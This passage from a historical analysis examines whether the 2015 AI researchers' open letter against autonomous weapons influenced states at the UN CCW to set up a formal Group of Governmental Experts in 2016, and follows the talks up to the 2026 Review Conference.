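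Both demands included the phrase "meaningful human control", which, according to Gizmodo Australia, Article 36 had coined in a 2013 memo to CCW delegates. By the end of the first informal meeting in May 2014, it was the main point of agreement for many governments. In the opening debate of April 2015, Wareham counted 18 states that expressed interest in it, although France found it "too vague". Diplomats who used the phrase after July 2015 were therefore not necessarily echoing the letter.

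The campaign considered a duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control equivalent to a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The researchers proposed a narrower ban in their letter, which would not cover a defensive weapon that operates without such control, even though that weapon would break the campaign's rule.

### The company letter of 2017

The second letter, which Walsh helped organise, came out in Melbourne in August 2017, at the same AI conference series as the first. Its signatories came from 26 countries, according to the Future of Life Institute's press release *Killer robots* (2017). One signatory, Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath, had spoken at a campaign side event in Geneva in April 2015, so the campaign had support in the industry before either letter.

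This letter suited the Geneva talks much better, since it was addressed to the CCW and the signatories offered the new formal group the help of their companies' engineers. They also complained that the group's first meeting, due to start that day, had been cancelled because some states had not paid their UN contributions. But *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* never uses the word "ban". The signatories ask governments to prevent an arms race and to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The press release did call for a ban, and Fortune (2017) noted that the letter itself was "more circumspect". Many readers probably missed the difference, since headlines such as IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* followed the press release.

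In its coverage of the second letter, Common Dreams (2017) quoted The Guardian as reporting that the 2015 letter had "helped push the UN into formal talks", but the quoted passage contains no evidence for this.

Within about a week of the company letter's release, the campaign brought it to diplomats at an informal event that Germany held on autonomous weapons. In *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Germany's Informal Event*, Wareham drew attention to the letter because it was "specifically addressed" to the CCW, and quoted several passages. The letter did not call for a ban, but she said that many of its signatories had also signed the 2015 letter, which did, so delegates should treat the new letter as supporting that earlier call.

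In the same speech, Wareham reminded delegates how the subject had reached them. She cited Christof Heyns's report to the Human Rights Council in May 2013, then the three informal meetings, and said that the campaign had "worked for and supported" the decision to create the formal group. She left the 2015 letter out of this history, although she had mentioned it moments earlier and had good reason to praise its signatories.

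In May 2018 Kane wrote that, as far as she knew, nobody had yet taken up the companies' offer of technical advice, and that few AI specialists had attended the formal group's meeting the month before.

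## How states moved from informal talks to a formal group

Goose cited the letter at the CCW's annual meeting in November 2015 and asked for a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Governments did not agree to one until thirteen months later. If the letter helped to change their minds, there should be some sign of it in what they said during those months, or in which governments changed position and when.

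### November 2015: one new clause

On 13 November 2015 the CCW's members agreed to a third week of informal talks. The mandate, which UNODA reproduces, was almost the same as in the two previous years, except for a new clause under which the meeting "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work" for the Review Conference in December 2016. Ravinatha Aryasinha, the Sri Lankan ambassador who presided, secured agreement to this clause. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More talks in 2016 but little ambition* (2015) welcomed it as an improvement but complained that the decision showed no sense of urgency. Delegates used the clause five months later to propose the formal group.

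Many governments had wanted more. Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots*, an account by a member organisation of the campaign, lists eleven that called for more formal talks before the Review Conference. Six of them (Austria, Croatia, Ireland, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and Switzerland) had already backed a formal group in April 2015, three months before the letter. Wareham counted at least a dozen supporters at that point, including Germany, Finland, Greece and Pakistan. Human Rights Watch (2015) was also asking for a formal group, with three to four weeks of meetings a year.

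The other five were China, the Holy See, Mexico, Poland and Sri Lanka. If the letter won over any governments between April and November, these are the most likely ones, though neither list is complete and some of the five may have held the view all along. China also had its own reason, because in April it had asked for "more representative and universal" discussions, and a formal group would have key documents in all the official UN languages, which makes it easier for developing countries to take part.

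Russia argued that it was "premature to step up the mandate" because the weapons were still a "virtual technology" without working models. The letter's forecast that they would be feasible within "years, not decades", which Goose cited at the same meeting, was a direct answer to this argument. Russia kept objecting for another year.

Discussions the month before, at the General Assembly's First Committee in New York, are a more promising sign of the letter's influence. At least 32 states raised autonomous weapons there, up from 23 in 2014 and 16 in 2013, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Concern & support at First Committee* (2015). The letter had come out three months earlier, and Walsh briefed delegates on 20 October. Costa Rica, which hosted the briefing with the campaign, backed a formal group a week later. Kuwait, which had never spoken publicly on the subject, warned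 about artificial intelligence in weapons on 26 and 30 October.

But Costa Rica referred to concerns that states had expressed since 2013, and neither country mentioned the researchers. The campaign published extracts from the speeches, and the extracts for the 21 states from Algeria to the Netherlands contain no reference to the letter. The number of states raising the subject had also grown by seven the year before, when there was no letter, so the increase of nine in 2015 may just have continued the trend.

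### April 2016: four drafts in a week

Representatives of 94 countries came to the third informal meeting, an unusually high number. Michael Biontino, the German ambassador who chaired it, began the week by asking governments what they expected the meeting to recommend. Most of those that spoke in the opening debate supported a formal group, and none opposed it. On Tuesday, copies of Biontino's first draft were already going round the room while non-governmental organisations gave speeches demanding stronger action.

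States bargained in three rounds of informal consultations, one on Wednesday evening and two over lunch. They accepted Biontino's fourth version shortly before six on Friday evening. Wareham, who attended for the campaign, described the negotiations as intense.

States agreed only that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a Group of Governmental Experts, which would try to agree on "possible recommendations on options". A proposal for about six weeks of meetings over 2017 and 2018 had wide support, but states put off deciding on the length.

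Delegations found it hardest to agree on wording about human control. Many wanted "meaningful human control", while the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of its own 2012 policy. The final text stresses the importance of views on "appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force". Biontino called this a rapprochement between the two camps, and Wareham called it awkward. The new phrase is weaker than either of the ones it replaced, since a soldier who only switches a weapon on is in some sense involved. The compromise also dropped "meaningful human control", the main expression that the letter and the diplomatic debate had in common.

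Several governments accepted the text without enthusiasm. China was not satisfied but could accept it. At India's request, the words "in the context of LAWS" were added after a reference to legal reviews of new weapons. Russia said that the recommendations were informal and would not prejudge what the Review Conference decided. It still thought formal talks were premature, but its reason was now that states held "divergent and conflicting positions" on what they were discussing.

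The recommendations list topics for the group, and two of them, the risk of an arms race and the spread of the weapons to armed groups, were also the letter's main fears. Delegates had raised both in April 2015, before the letter was published, so the overlap doesn't show that the researchers influenced the list. Britain had asked whether the weapons would encourage arms races. Iraq had told the meeting that Islamic State had bought armed drones on the black market, and asked how to keep autonomous weapons away from terrorists. When Biontino introduced his draft, he said that every element came from the previous year's discussions or from those of the day before.

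Wareham's account of the week summarises dozens of government statements and does not report that any of them cited the letter. This is some evidence that none did, because she tends to record small details. Her 2015 account noted that the World Council of Churches referred to Russell's talk three days after he gave it. A government quoting thousands of AI researchers in support of a ban would have been good news for the campaign, so she would probably have recorded it. But her account is a summary, and a delegate may have mentioned the letter in the consultations, which were off the record.

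### Weapons that do not exist

At the same meeting, 16 states, including the United States, Russia, Israel, Britain and France, affirmed that lethal autonomous weapons systems did not exist. This was consistent with the researchers' forecast that such weapons could arrive within a few years. Governments drew different conclusions from the weapons' absence. Egypt asked why it was difficult to ban something that nobody had yet, and Mexico wanted a ban for the same reason, while Russia had concluded that there was nothing to negotiate.

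The definitions made the forecast even harder to use. Britain described a fully autonomous weapon as one that understands what a commander intends to do and "perhaps more importantly why". The letter's armed quadcopter has no such understanding, so Britain could accept everything the researchers said about quadcopters and still maintain, as it had in 2015, that lethal autonomous weapons "may never exist". By 2016 much of the argument in Geneva was about which machines a treaty should cover, and the researchers' expertise gave them no special authority on that question.

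### China and Stephen Hawking

China is the only government that cited people who signed the letter, but it probably did not get the idea from the letter. According to The New Atlantis, China noted warnings by Russell and Hawking about superintelligent AI that escapes human control in its opening statement in April 2015. The letter did not yet exist, and Russell was not due to speak until that afternoon. The magazine's account may be second-hand, because its writer missed most of the opening statements. Wareham's summary of China's remarks mentions "cold-blooded killing" and the strategic balance but no scientists.

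The second reference is better documented. In April 2016, after a session on the state of the technology, China noted that experts had described the systems as safe by design, yet "many experts, including Stephen Hawking" said that AI might wipe out the human race. Hawking had endorsed the letter, but extinction is not among its arguments, so China was apparently thinking of his more general warnings about AI.

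China's position was unclear. Reaching Critical Will listed it among the states that called for a ban in November 2015, but the campaign omitted China from its list the following April. China declined to define the weapons, although it proposed at both the 2015 and 2016 meetings to "preemptively ban certain evil weapons".

In December 2016, China submitted a position paper to the Review Conference. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Moving forward in 2016* reports that China found "uncertainties" about whether existing law was adequate, supported a legally binding instrument and cited the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. No other permanent member of the Security Council had gone that far. Campaigners had been pressing this precedent for some time, and Human Rights Watch had given delegates a memorandum on it in November 2015.

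### Who backed a ban

During 2016 the number of states calling for a ban rose from nine to 19, by the campaign's count.

| When they were first on record | States |
|---|---|
| By April 2015 | Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, Holy See, Pakistan, Palestine |
| November 2015 | Zimbabwe |
| April 2016 | Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico, Nicaragua |
| December 2016 | Argentina, Guatemala, Panama, Peru, Venezuela |

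Eleven of the 19 joined after the letter. Only Zimbabwe did so in 2015, when the letter was news. Ten more followed in 2016, nine of them Latin American. The letter was in English and researchers around the world signed it, so it does not obviously explain the concentration in Latin America. Governments in the region may have influenced each other, and Latin American campaigners had begun to attend the Geneva meetings in April 2015.

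These states gave mostly legal and moral reasons. Mexico doubted that the weapons could distinguish civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack was proportionate. Costa Rica argued that machines, which are amoral and do not die, should not decide who lives. Chile worried about losing human control, and its representative told the campaign to "put us on the list".

The longer list of supporters did little to bring about the formal group. Decisions required consensus, so the campaign needed Russia to stop objecting, and ten more supporters could not override its objection.

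### December 2016: Russia gives way

By the end of the summer, the outcome depended largely on Russia. Roele (2016), in *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*, described widespread support for the group at the preparatory meeting that ended on 2 September. Reaching Critical Will (2016) reported that the vast majority of states that spoke on the subject at the Review Conference were in favour. Only Russia explicitly opposed the group. It had "major doubts" about the need for a formal group and wanted an agreed definition of the weapons first.

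The April recommendations had made a working definition one of the group's tasks, so Russia was asking states to finish part of the group's work before they set up the group.

On 16 December Russia let the decision through. *Talks to Explore ‘Killer Robots’ Ban* (Abramson, 2017) reports that Russia had thought it too early for formal discussions but "ultimately did not block consensus". The campaign mentions Wareham's trip to Moscow in September but does not explain why Russia changed its mind. Russia conceded little, though. The group would have ten days of meetings in 2017, far less than the six weeks over two years that many states had wanted in April. It could not negotiate a treaty, and it would work by consensus, so Russia could still block any decision it opposed.

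In April 2015, France wanted to renew the informal mandate unchanged, Britain asked for another informal meeting, and the United States was flexible. By December 2016, all three supported the formal group. They hoped to use it to share good practice in the legal review of new weapons and to make those reviews more transparent. Several governments were thus able to vote for the group while opposing a ban.

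The CCW's final document refers to the April recommendations and welcomes the three informal meetings. Neither the decision nor the paragraph on those meetings mentions the researchers. The conference named Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian ambassador, as chair, although in April 2015 India had been "cautious" about setting up such a group.

### Why states set up the group

Most of the move to a formal group can be explained without the letter. A Group of Governmental Experts was the obvious next step, since the CCW had used such groups for two decades to deal with landmines, explosive remnants of war and cluster munitions. Article 36's *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016) noted that earlier groups had led to new binding protocols. That record explains why campaigners wanted a group and helps explain why Russia did not.

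The timing followed from the next Review Conference, which was due in late 2016. In April 2015 Pakistan was already proposing a group that would report to that conference, and Finland also told delegates to keep it in mind. The new clause in the November 2015 mandate then set an output and a deadline for the April 2016 meeting.

The conference also had few other achievements. SIPRI concluded that it had failed to deal effectively with incendiary weapons, explosive weapons in populated areas or new technology in warfare. Acheson (2016), in *CCW Report, Vol. 4, No. 6*, noted that states had agreed only to put several other subjects on the next year's agenda. A legal commentator at Just Security (2016) called the new group the conference's most significant outcome, but said it showed only that countries were willing to keep talking for another year. Delegates who wanted the week to produce a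 result had a strong reason to agree to the group.

Biontino's diplomacy probably also mattered. He circulated a draft early, kept rewriting it and found a phrase on human involvement that both camps could accept. His government had favoured a formal group since April 2015, but as a place to discuss transparency measures.

None of these explanations fully accounts for Russia's decision to give way, and neither does the letter. Russia had heard the researchers' forecast in November 2015 and was still calling the talks premature the following April. The letter could more plausibly have affected governments such as Britain and France by making it harder to dismiss the subject as speculation, which would fit the timing of their change of position. But none of their known statements link that change to the letter, and by 2016 they also had a more ordinary reason to agree, since almost everyone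 else wanted the group.

### The claim that the letter pushed the UN into formal talks

In August 2017 The Guardian wrote that the 2015 letter had "helped push the UN into formal talks", as quoted by Common Dreams. In IT Pro's *Elon Musk and 115 robotics experts write to the UN*, the writer went further and wondered whether the company letter had fewer signatories because many academics felt that "getting the talks started in the first place" was victory enough. The 2015 letter cannot have started the talks, because they began in May 2014.

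The Guardian's claim that the letter "helped" is plausible in its timing, since states set up the formal group seventeen months later, and it is hard to disprove. Goose used the letter to argue for the group, Costa Rica endorsed the group a week after hosting Walsh, and several states appear among the group's supporters only after July 2015. Good evidence that the letter helped would be a government that changed its position because of it or said the researchers had persuaded it, but no government is known to have done either. The campaign had a strong interest in saying that the letter helped, yet its review of 2016 credits Wareham's outreach and does not mention the letter.

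### What the formal group has produced

The group was to meet in April 2017 if states paid their contributions by 1 March, and otherwise in August. It missed both dates because a small number of states had not paid (Human Rights Watch, 2017), and it first met in November.

Nine years later the group had a provisional draft text but still no authority to negotiate. Support for going further had grown a great deal. On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which can decide by majority vote, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons for the fourth year in a row. The campaign counted 163 states in favour.

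The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva a few weeks later, and the campaign called on states to support a strong negotiating mandate. Russia had dropped its opposition to the formal group in 2016, but it did not yield this time. The members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, and that instrument could be a treaty or a nonbinding political declaration.
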